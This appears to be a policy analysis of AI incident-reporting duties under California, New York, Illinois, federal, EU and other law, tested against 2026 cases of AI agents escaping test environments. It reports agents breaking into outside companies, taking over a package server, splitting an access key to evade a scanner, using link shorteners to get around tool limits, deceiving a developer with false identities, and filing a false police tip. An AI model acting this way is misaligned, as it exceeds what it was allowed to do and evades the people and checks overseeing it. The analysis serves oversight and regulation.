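The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop these practices, and it seeks penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. These claims do not depend on whether the attack was a critical safety incident. A claim that OpenAI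 had failed to file a report would have been awkward, because the state's own emergency office had said that no report was due.

During the investigation, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), leaving at least 53 undisclosed. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, so the admission does not by itself show that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline.

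Nobody outside the case can tell how serious the other incidents were. The complaint says OpenAI refused to give details of everything it knew about and mostly handed over public material and redacted messages. OpenAI disputes this. In NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), a spokesperson says the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that the company has engaged constructively with the state. No court has yet tested either account.

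OpenAI's disclosure policy now goes further than the statute. Reuters reports that in September the company promised to lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". The policy is voluntary, so OpenAI decides how to apply it and can withdraw it.

### California's plans to widen the duty

On 18 September Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including ways to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

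In November, a panel of four experts recommended that developers report more kinds of incident, and do so within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The wider definition matters more, because under Cal OES's reading of the present one, a 48-hour limit would still have produced no report about Hugging Face.

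None of this was law in early December. Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations and that he would order agencies to prepare for them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). Chris Micheli, an expert on the legislature interviewed in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session* (2026), thought a special session in December unlikely because the legislature was to meet only for a short organising session on 7 December and then adjourn until 4 January. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor on 4 January, has promised to work with lawmakers on "full incident reporting". Until they pass a bill, the 2025 text still applies to developers.

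### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 give developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Both laws use the term "critical safety incident", as California's does. Arnold and Llerena say the three states define it identically, while Fischer and Presta call the definitions essentially the same.

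A developer that has done the analysis for California has therefore done most of it for the other two states. If the Hugging Face attack happened again in 2027, the developer's lawyer would again have to rely on the deception clause. A California official's opinion does not bind officials in New York or Illinois, who might read "materially increased catastrophic risk" more broadly than Cal OES did. A cautious developer might then report to all three states, if only to avoid explaining why it had told one and not the others.

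The shorter deadline would matter most for developers that are slow to give notice, as OpenAI was after the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI eventually wrote to the Australian government through a general public inbox. Because that breach injured nobody, a similar one at an American portal would probably not be reportable in any of the three states.

### Whether any known incident clearly qualifies

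Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no break-out had clearly met the states' definition. The best-documented cases support them.

| Event | Closest part of the definition | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. | Deception of the developer | Agreement that the attack showed materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious software package, which 15 real systems run. | Loss of control | Death or injury |
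| OpenAI's agent enters the Medicare portal. | Loss of control | Death or injury |
| Mythos 5 uses false identities to press a developer on GitHub to accept malicious code. | Deception of the developer | The model deceived outsiders, and the UK's AI Security Institute was running the test. |
| Claude uses link shorteners to get around limits on its web tools. | Deception of the developer | Any sign of catastrophic risk |
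| An OpenAI agent splits a secret access key into pieces to evade security controls and publishes it on GitHub. | Deception of the developer | Whose controls it evaded, and any sign of catastrophic risk |

The access key incident that ITWeb describes shows how much the condition on catastrophic risk limits what developers must report. The agent was trying to obtain another team's work, and it split up the key so that a scanner wouldn't recognise it, which is a good example of a deceptive technique. If the scanner belonged to OpenAI, the agent also used that technique against its developer's controls. Even then, the event would not be reportable unless it also showed that a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage had become materially more likely.

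The word "clearly" matters in Fischer and Presta's claim, because the Hugging Face incident arguably qualifies and a developer could have defended reporting it. The claim also rests on public cases. At least 53 of OpenAI's incidents were not public when California sued, and a developer may have confidentially reported an incident to Cal OES that nobody else knows about. The office's first annual summary could show whether it has received any such reports.

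### Federal rules that may apply by accident

According to a Reuters explainer that CNA published on 16 September, developers have no general federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities. Some older laws can apply to an AI incident, but whether they do depends little on what the agent did.

The Securities and Exchange Commission requires companies with publicly traded shares to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The disclosure covers the likely effect on the company's finances and operations. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but Gemini's entry into three outside firms would hardly have changed its financial results. An agent could seriously damage a small charity's systems without affecting a large developer's investors. The requirement does not apply to privately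 held developers.

All 50 states require notice when a data breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. Federal statutes also cover some companies in fields such as healthcare and finance. Whether these laws apply depends on the type of data, and the duty to notify can fall on the company that suffered the breach. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face. If those had contained personal information covered by these laws, Hugging Face might have had to notify people about the attack. Fischer and Presta say that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data.

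Two other federal powers can be used only after the government has heard of an incident, and neither requires a developer to report one. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. Criminal prosecution is harder, because the main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta think that an agent acting by itself leaves no clear culprit, while the Reuters explainer suggests that prosecutors could argue that the developer knowingly or recklessly allowed the misconduct.

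A bill in Congress, which the Reuters explainer describes but does not name, would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Because it covers attempts, it could apply to events that California's law leaves out, including some in which the developer's controls worked. It had not become law by 30 November, when Fischer and Presta wrote that no federal statute clearly required companies to report break-outs. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, it will lapse and a sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

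Other proposals in Congress aim to prevent incidents. One would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. Another would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that developers are taking reasonable precautions. More than 20 state attorneys general, including Bonta, have urged Congress to regulate large models, according to ITWeb.

### The White House task force

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and gave it 120 days to make recommendations, which are due on 1 February 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. According to MeriTalk, he said on 17 October that incident reporting was a central priority and that the task force was considering mandatory rules. He wants a timely and comprehensive process for companies and federal agencies to identify harm and coordinate their response.

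Clayton cited no statute that requires developers to report to the task force, and he named no penalty for failing to report. The White House accord that he says the work builds on is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". The reporting practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October are also voluntary. Clayton has still spoken as though developers already have obligations, saying of AI systems that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." After the visa applications came to light, the government told Anthropic to help those affected and patch their systems.

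A developer might cooperate with a task force that advises the president because it fears stricter rules or the loss of government business. Those pressures are weakest when the government doesn't know about the incident, which is when a report would be most useful. To make reporting an enforceable duty, the administration would need a new statute or an agency that already has the power to require reports.

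California law could make a voluntary federal reporting standard binding on developers that choose to follow it. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal standard instead of California's, and would violate state law if it failed to meet that standard. The federal standard would have to cover critical safety incidents as strictly as SB 53 does, but it could also cover many of the events that SB 53 leaves out.

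## What developers must report in the European Union and elsewhere

The AI Act, a law the European Union (EU) passed in 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission (the EU's executive) that supervises general-purpose models. OpenAI and Anthropic both filed reports in 2026. But Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in November that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

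### Which models the duty covers

The duty covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk that comes specifically from abilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can contest this. California's threshold is ten times as high, so a model can fall under the European duty but not the Californian one.

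The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the safety part of its Code of Practice, a voluntary set of instructions for complying with the Act. In a statement printed with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts said they had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update the threshold. Otherwise, the AI Office could receive many reports about models well behind the frontier.

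The reporting duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) adds that the Commission can also cut a company off from the EU market. The duty already existed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

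### What counts as a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The report must also cover possible corrective measures.

Article 3(49), in the Act's 2024 text, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

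- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Harm triggers reporting under the Act, but the threshold is much lower than in California's definition of catastrophic risk. One death is enough, however the model contributed to it. The Act also covers violations of rights, which California's definition leaves out.

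### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The Act doesn't say how many days "without undue delay" allows, so a developer can't know in advance whether waiting three weeks would break the law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) argues that without a stated period there is no point at which a developer breaches the duty. This slightly overstates the problem, because a court could still find a delay of several months undue.

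The Code supplies the missing numbers in Commitment 9. The deadline for the initial report depends on the type of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or self-copying of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
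| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A developer may miss these deadlines only in exceptional circumstances. A reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm is enough to require a report. A cyberattack has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because an attack may still be spreading.

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. This leaves less room for delay than California's rule, under which the period starts only once the developer has discovered an event that qualifies. In the Hugging Face case, the five days would have run from 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents.

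The Code also asks developers to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI system had attacked it while OpenAI was running thousands of hacking agents. A developer that followed this part of the Code carefully would have checked its own runs that day.

After the initial report, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Resolving an incident means repairing the harm where possible and taking measures to assess and reduce the risks behind it. The final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. The Code sets no limit on how long an incident may remain unresolved. If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the developer may cover them in one report, as long as it meets the deadline for the first one. Anthropic could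 therefore have reported its models' three break-ins together.

These deadlines bind only companies that have accepted them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety chapter, which contains the deadlines. Meta has not signed. It must still report under the Act, but it has not agreed to do so within a set number of days.

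### What a report contains

The initial report covers seven points:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm and the people or groups affected;
3. the chain of events;
4. the model involved;
5. the evidence of the model's involvement;
6. the developer's response;
7. anything the developer recommends that the authorities do.

Later reports add a root cause analysis, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. They also add patterns from the developer's monitoring that may be connected to the incident, such as data on near misses. If a developer doesn't know something yet, it says so in the report.

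This is far more than California's "short and plain statement". An account of the inputs and failed safeguards would include several things that Arnold and Llerena found missing from the Californian report, such as the agents' instructions. It also makes sense to ask for the cause later. Anthropic first explained its incidents in July, but its own experiments in September contradicted that explanation.

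On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. Its fields follow Commitment 9, and developers can use it to show that they comply with Article 55(1)(c), according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The law firm act legal suggests that the template lacks a field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Such a field would help officials who receive many updates on overlapping incidents.

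The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Under the Code, developers should also record relevant information before anything goes wrong, because it may be lost or overwritten by the time an incident is discovered. They must keep the documentation for at least five years.

The Code does not require a separate report for a near miss, which it defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Schwab and colleagues found that the AI Office would learn of a near miss fastest through an update to the developer's safety framework or to its Model Report, the risk assessment it submits before releasing a model. The developer makes that update only if it has reason to believe the near miss has materially undermined its case that the risk is acceptable, so the developer both sees the evidence and decides whether the AI Office is told.

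The AI Office can also learn of capability findings, which are not incidents under the Act, from the Model Report. The report comes late, though, because developers can begin using a model internally months before its release.

### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 contains another reporting duty, for AI systems used for purposes that the Act classes as high-risk, such as sorting emergency patients or ranking job applicants. The company that provides the finished system normally reports to a national authority. The company has 15 days to report in most cases, 10 after a death and 2 after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

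Suppose a hospital's triage system runs on a general-purpose model and wrongly sends home a patient, who dies. The system's provider must report the incident under Article 73. The model's developer may also have to report it to the AI Office under Article 55, because the model indirectly led to the death.

Under the 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, some providers now report directly to the AI Office instead of to national authorities, as Schwab and colleagues note. According to Mondaq, the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. The amendments also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Schwab and colleagues consider Article 73 already in force, but it will probably have little practical effect before those dates. Article 73 would not have covered the 2026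 break-ins in any case, because an agent in a hacking test is not a high-risk system.

### What the Commission received and what it asked for

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 21 July | OpenAI tells the Commission about Hugging Face. |
| By 30 July | Anthropic tells the Commission about its three incidents. |
| 2 August | The AI Office's enforcement powers take effect. |
| 24 or 29 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information. |
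| 9 October | Virkkunen names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients. |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends both companies further questions about their incidents. |

A Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission "bilaterally" before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI's notice therefore came within about a day of its discovery, and the Code's deadline for its initial report would have been 25 July. Anthropic identified its three incidents by 24 July, so its deadline would have been 29 July, one day before it went public. The official's remark doesn't show whether Anthropic met that deadline, or whether either notice contained everything an initial report needs.

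Virkkunen later confirmed that both companies had filed incident reports. The Act keeps what they send confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reports were complete.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler's date may be more reliable, because his company represents AI providers in the EU and he gives the document's title, "Simple request for information". The dates may also differ because the AI Office sent the requests in batches.

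Some requests were about safety and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others, sent to more than 30 companies, were about copyright and training data. dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies also received binding requests. A developer that ignores a request, or gives an incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

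OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) takes this from Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Euronews reported that the EU was investigating the two companies, but legally a request for information comes before formal proceedings. When Virkkunen met journalists in Lisbon in November, she still described opening an investigation as a possible next step. The AI Office was therefore using its legal powers to gather information, but had not opened a formal case against either company.

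On 6 November, 108 days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, which had happened in Europe and which models had caused them. Virkkunen said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

The design of the reporting duty also helps explain why the reports did not give an overall picture. Developers have to report only serious incidents. OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but many of those events may have fallen below the European threshold. Schwab and colleagues point out that each provider reports only on its own models, and that no law they studied requires any body to combine the reports. The same fault could therefore appear at four companies without any of them having to say so. Irregular's faulty test environments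 affected several developers in a similar way.

The AI Office has about 125 staff, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks this is far too few. The experts behind the Code's safety chapter wanted 200 people to implement the Act, 100 of them in the AI safety unit. Access to models also limits what the office can check. It took the EU months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos for testing because of US export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again.

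### The dispute over models in testing

Nearly all the known break-ins happened during training or evaluation. Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't cover these incidents.

The Commission disagrees. An official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the Act's rules during testing, but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

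Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, reject this interpretation. They say that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and leave Europeans "unprotected". Benifei's opinion carries weight because he helped to write the law. But the four are campaigning to close gaps in it, after the EU shelved plans to make it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm, so they have a reason to stress those gaps.

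Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, reads the Act as requiring developers to deal with safety risks before a model reaches the market. He notes that the recent incidents happened during testing, before the models were on the market. He adds that EU cybersecurity and data protection laws may still apply.

The Commission has a good practical argument. A model in testing may have fewer safeguards than the public version, so it would be strange if a law about dangerous models did not cover a test model that had broken into another company. The wording of Article 2(8) supports the Commission less, because it makes no exception for a model that escapes. It makes an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase better describes a planned trial outside the laboratory than an accident.

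The Code covers more than the Act does on the critics' reading. Signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, and a company facing a fine could argue that the Act never applied.

In the Hugging Face case, the Commission could avoid part of the dispute because about 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also a public product. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, the exclusion for work before release doesn't obviously cover tests run after that. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, but the Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. OpenAI could answer that the attack would have happened without Sol. The critics' argument is much stronger for the other agents, which ran on an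 unreleased research model.

Even if the Commission is right, it would get no early warning. When OpenAI's agents took over the company's own package server in June, they had not yet affected the EU market in any obvious way. Whether an incident affected that market may also decide if the AI Office can pursue it, which explains why the office asked in November which incidents had happened in Europe.

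### Whether a break-in is serious enough

Even if the Act applies, it is uncertain whether a break-in that kills nobody, disrupts no infrastructure and does no great damage counts as a serious incident. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a "serious cybersecurity breach", but the Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), doesn't mention cybersecurity. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation.

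On a narrow reading, developers must report a breach only if it also causes one of the four harms in Article 3(49), and the Code merely sets a shorter deadline for doing so. On a broader reading, they must report any serious breach, even if it causes none of those harms. The narrow reading is closer to the Act's text, but the broader one fits the Code's purpose better, because a developer can rarely establish within five days what harm an intrusion will lead to.

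The attack on Hugging Face might qualify even on the narrow reading. The agents copied passwords, private code and private datasets. If the data included personal information about Europeans, the AI Office could argue that the attack infringed data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. The office could also treat the cost of repairing the systems as serious harm to property, though no known loss was very large.

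The table applies the Code to the main events of 2026, on the assumption that the Act reaches models in testing.

| Event | Closest category | Initial report due | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over its package server. | Cybersecurity breach | Between 9 and 12 July, five days after responders found out | The agents had attacked only OpenAI's own system. |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face. | Cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Article 3(49) does not list cybersecurity breaches. |
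| Anthropic's models break into three companies. | Cybersecurity breach | 29 July | The incidents may have had no effect in the EU. |
| OpenAI's agents fill DseWiki with messages. | Harm to property | 15 days after OpenAI became aware of its agents' involvement | The moderator lost many evenings, but the wiki kept its old pages. |
| Claude sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police. | None that clearly fits | No deadline | The tip did no known harm. |
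| OpenAI designates GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity. | None | No deadline | This is a capability finding, which belongs in the Model Report. |

The takeover of the package server matters most, because a report on it would have been due at about the time the agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July. The AI Office would have learned from that report that agents in a hacking test had already defeated one of OpenAI's controls. But OpenAI would have had to report the takeover only if both the Act's scope and its definition of a serious incident are read broadly. The Commission has publicly defended a broad reading only of the scope, and only for events that affect the EU market.

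Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the companies "always" have to report when there is an incident, which suggests a broad view of what is reportable. OpenAI and Anthropic did file reports, but a careful company may report without accepting that the law requires it to, so their reports don't settle what the law requires. The Commission could clarify this with guidance.

### Britain, China, Australia and other countries

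Outside the EU, binding duties on developers to report incidents are rare. Schwab and colleagues compared the rules of twenty jurisdictions as they stood on 30 July 2026, leaving out the United States and China. Only the EU had a binding duty in force for AI providers to report serious incidents. Eight of the twenty, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, had no duty of any kind to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI.

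The United Kingdom has no law that requires a frontier developer to report an incident. The study found two British provisions on the subject, one in a non-binding template for evaluations and the other concerning public authorities. The AI Security Institute can test a model but cannot compel its developer to change it. Britain therefore still has the gap that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience described in 2024. Hamish Hobbs, the Centre's director of AI policy, told Soares that current safeguards against AI threats are "entirely inadequate" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

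South Korea has binding rules for developers of large models, but they include no channel for reporting incidents. Under its guidelines for the financial sector, banks and similar companies should immediately report any actual or possible AI incident that could threaten the wider system. This covers near misses more directly than the EU's Code, because the company doesn't first have to judge whether its safety case still holds. But the guidelines are voluntary and don't apply to AI developers as such.

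India relies partly on its existing system for cyber incidents, which has a six-hour reporting deadline. It also plans a national database of AI incidents, and reports to it would carry no threat of a penalty. Schwab and colleagues found no other country that had deliberately left out penalties to encourage reporting.

China also relies on general cybersecurity law. Rules in force since November 2025 give network operators four hours to report a cybersecurity incident above a set severity, or one hour if it involves critical infrastructure. These deadlines are much shorter than the EU's, but the rules concern damage to networks and data. A Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face would have to report an intrusion, but the developer whose agent caused it might not have to unless its own network was also affected. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to report illegal content they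 discover. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exclude models that a company is still developing and has not yet offered.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Only six had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Seven had relatively stable arrangements for notifying other countries of risks and holding joint exercises, which matter because an agent can easily be run in one country and do damage in another.

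Australia was in that position when OpenAI's agent got into its Medicare statistics portal in June. At the end of July, the only Australian provision on incident reporting that addressed AI developers was non-binding guidance, according to Schwab and colleagues. Australia's AI safety institute had no enforcement powers. OpenAI told the government between 10 and 40 days after discovering the breach, and the prime minister then announced the intrusions. If Australia had imposed the Code's five-day deadline, the government would have heard between 5 and 35 days sooner.

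## Writing a duty that would capture these events

A shorter deadline helps only if the law covers the event, and most of the 2026 incidents fell outside the reporting laws or were borderline cases. A legislature that wants such events reported must also decide what triggers a report, who sends it, who reads it and what happens to the sender.

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied these decisions in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and healthcare, and asked which designs might suit AI. They wrote before the break-ins of 2026. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that the think tank published in September 2026, responds to those break-ins with seven recommendations:

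1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable attribution of agents.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage candid, early reports by piloting safe harbours, which limit how anyone can use a report against the company that sent it.
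7. Make developers plan their repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

Investigation and repair come after a report has arrived. The other recommendations bear on the duty itself.

### Learning from failures or punishing them

A government may want incident reports to help the industry learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try to do both, because people won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. A government with both aims may need two systems.

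American pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report errors and close calls to the widely admired Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, but NASA, which has no power over them, runs ASRS on its behalf. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA cannot use the reports in enforcement, with certain exceptions. ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year.

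American railways copied the model with much less success. NASA also runs the railways' Confidential Close Call Reporting System, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. A trusted operator and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to get most companies to join. The FAA had involved the industry from the start, and it runs some of its other voluntary programmes with the unions. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily than railways, since developers compete fiercely, guard technical details and have almost no unionised staff.

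Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have a voluntary agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to models and capabilities of concern (Future of Life Institute, 2025). None of these categories clearly covers an agent that leaves its task without being asked to. The institute also found it unclear how the companies use the agreement.

Medicine relies more on mandatory reporting. By one estimate that Wei and Heim cite, device manufacturers with a legal duty to report send 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the main American database of harm from drugs and medical devices, and everyone else, including the doctors and patients who saw the harm, sends the rest. Mandatory reporting can also change how companies behave. State laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%,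 possibly because companies took more care.

For AI, the case for a legal duty on developers is stronger, because they hold most of the evidence and, as LawAI points out, might otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious events. A confidential channel like ASRS could then add to what the authority knows by taking reports from individual engineers and testers, but the rail figures suggest that the authority should not depend on it.

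### What triggers a report

A law can require reports of every possible problem, list the types of event to report, or set a threshold based on an outcome, on the system's behaviour or on a breach of procedure. Wei and Heim leave open which of these suits AI, but they give examples of companies using unclear wording and loopholes to avoid reporting. When the US road safety regulator did not make clear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that the defects existed or that they concerned safety. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the same faults the regulator had identified. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% in states that closed this loophole.

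If a trigger depends on an agent's intent, or on whether a catastrophe has become "materially" more likely, a developer's lawyers can similarly argue that it wasn't met. It is much easier to establish whether an agent entered another company's server.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill, takes the list approach. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would have to report attempts by a model to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, theft of weights, and capabilities such as attacking critical infrastructure. The list could cover the designation of GPT-6 Astra as Critical and the takeover of OpenAI's package server. It less clearly covers the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because Claude was not evading anyone when it filled in the form. A general clause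 about unauthorised effects on outsiders would cover the tip.

#### Near misses and the fear of a flood

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses. Wei and Heim define a near miss as any event that could have caused harm but didn't, which would include most of the control incidents of 2026. Near misses are valuable partly because there are so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. Another estimate is that up to 300 near misses occur for every harmful event.

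A duty to report near misses could bring in more trivial reports than an authority can handle, depending on how it defines a near miss. If AI developers had ten harmful incidents between them in a year, and the hospital ratio of 300 near misses per harmful incident applied, they would have 3,000 near misses, or about eight a day. A properly staffed office could handle that many, since ASRS has received more than 100 reports a day on average. But nobody has measured the ratio for AI, and a definition loose enough to include every denied command would produce millions of reports.

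The duty should ask for different amounts of detail for different events. Each case of an agent crossing a boundary would require a prompt individual report. Near misses in the narrower American sense, where the agent had not yet crossed a boundary, could go into a quarterly summary. A routine refusal by a working permission check would require neither. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists triage of incident information among the choices California must make early in implementing its law, and a summary in a standard format would make triage easier.

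Most existing near-miss systems are voluntary, and researchers agree that authorities should not punish people for reporting their own near misses. A law could require a summary of near misses and still follow this principle if the only offence were withholding or falsifying the summary. If reporting AI near misses were entirely voluntary, the developers that report least would benefit because their records would look cleanest.

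### Which stages of a model's life the duty covers

A reporting duty that starts at public release would miss nearly all of the 2026 incidents, although it would be easy to administer and would spare researchers from filing forms about unfinished work. Frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them, according to *Scaling Securely*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. GovAI would therefore extend the duty to training, evaluation and internal use.

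Researchers who deliberately tempt models to lie or to disable a monitor need an exemption, like the one in California's deception clause. It should apply only if the tester meant to elicit the behaviour and the behaviour stayed inside the test. OpenAI was testing for hacking ability when its agents entered Hugging Face, so an exemption that required only the tester's intent might have excused the break-in.

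### Who has to report

Legislatures have mostly placed the duty to report on the developers of the largest models. The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, would require incident reports from every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have further duties, such as an annual independent audit. Because the duty to report incidents depends only on computing power, it would also cover a laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing yet.

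Such a threshold works better for deciding which developers must report than for deciding which models they must report on. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip, may be too small to count as a frontier model, but Anthropic is clearly a frontier developer. The duty could cover all the AI agents of any developer above the threshold.

The duty to report should also cover outside evaluators. Irregular's test environments let models from several developers reach real companies, and Trajectory Labs was running the agents that targeted Epoch AI. If only the developer has a duty, the authority has to wait for the evaluator to tell the developer.

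The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers, and hearing from more groups adds information. In a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added details to another 7% that others had also reported. The study estimated that about 9% of collisions still went unreported.

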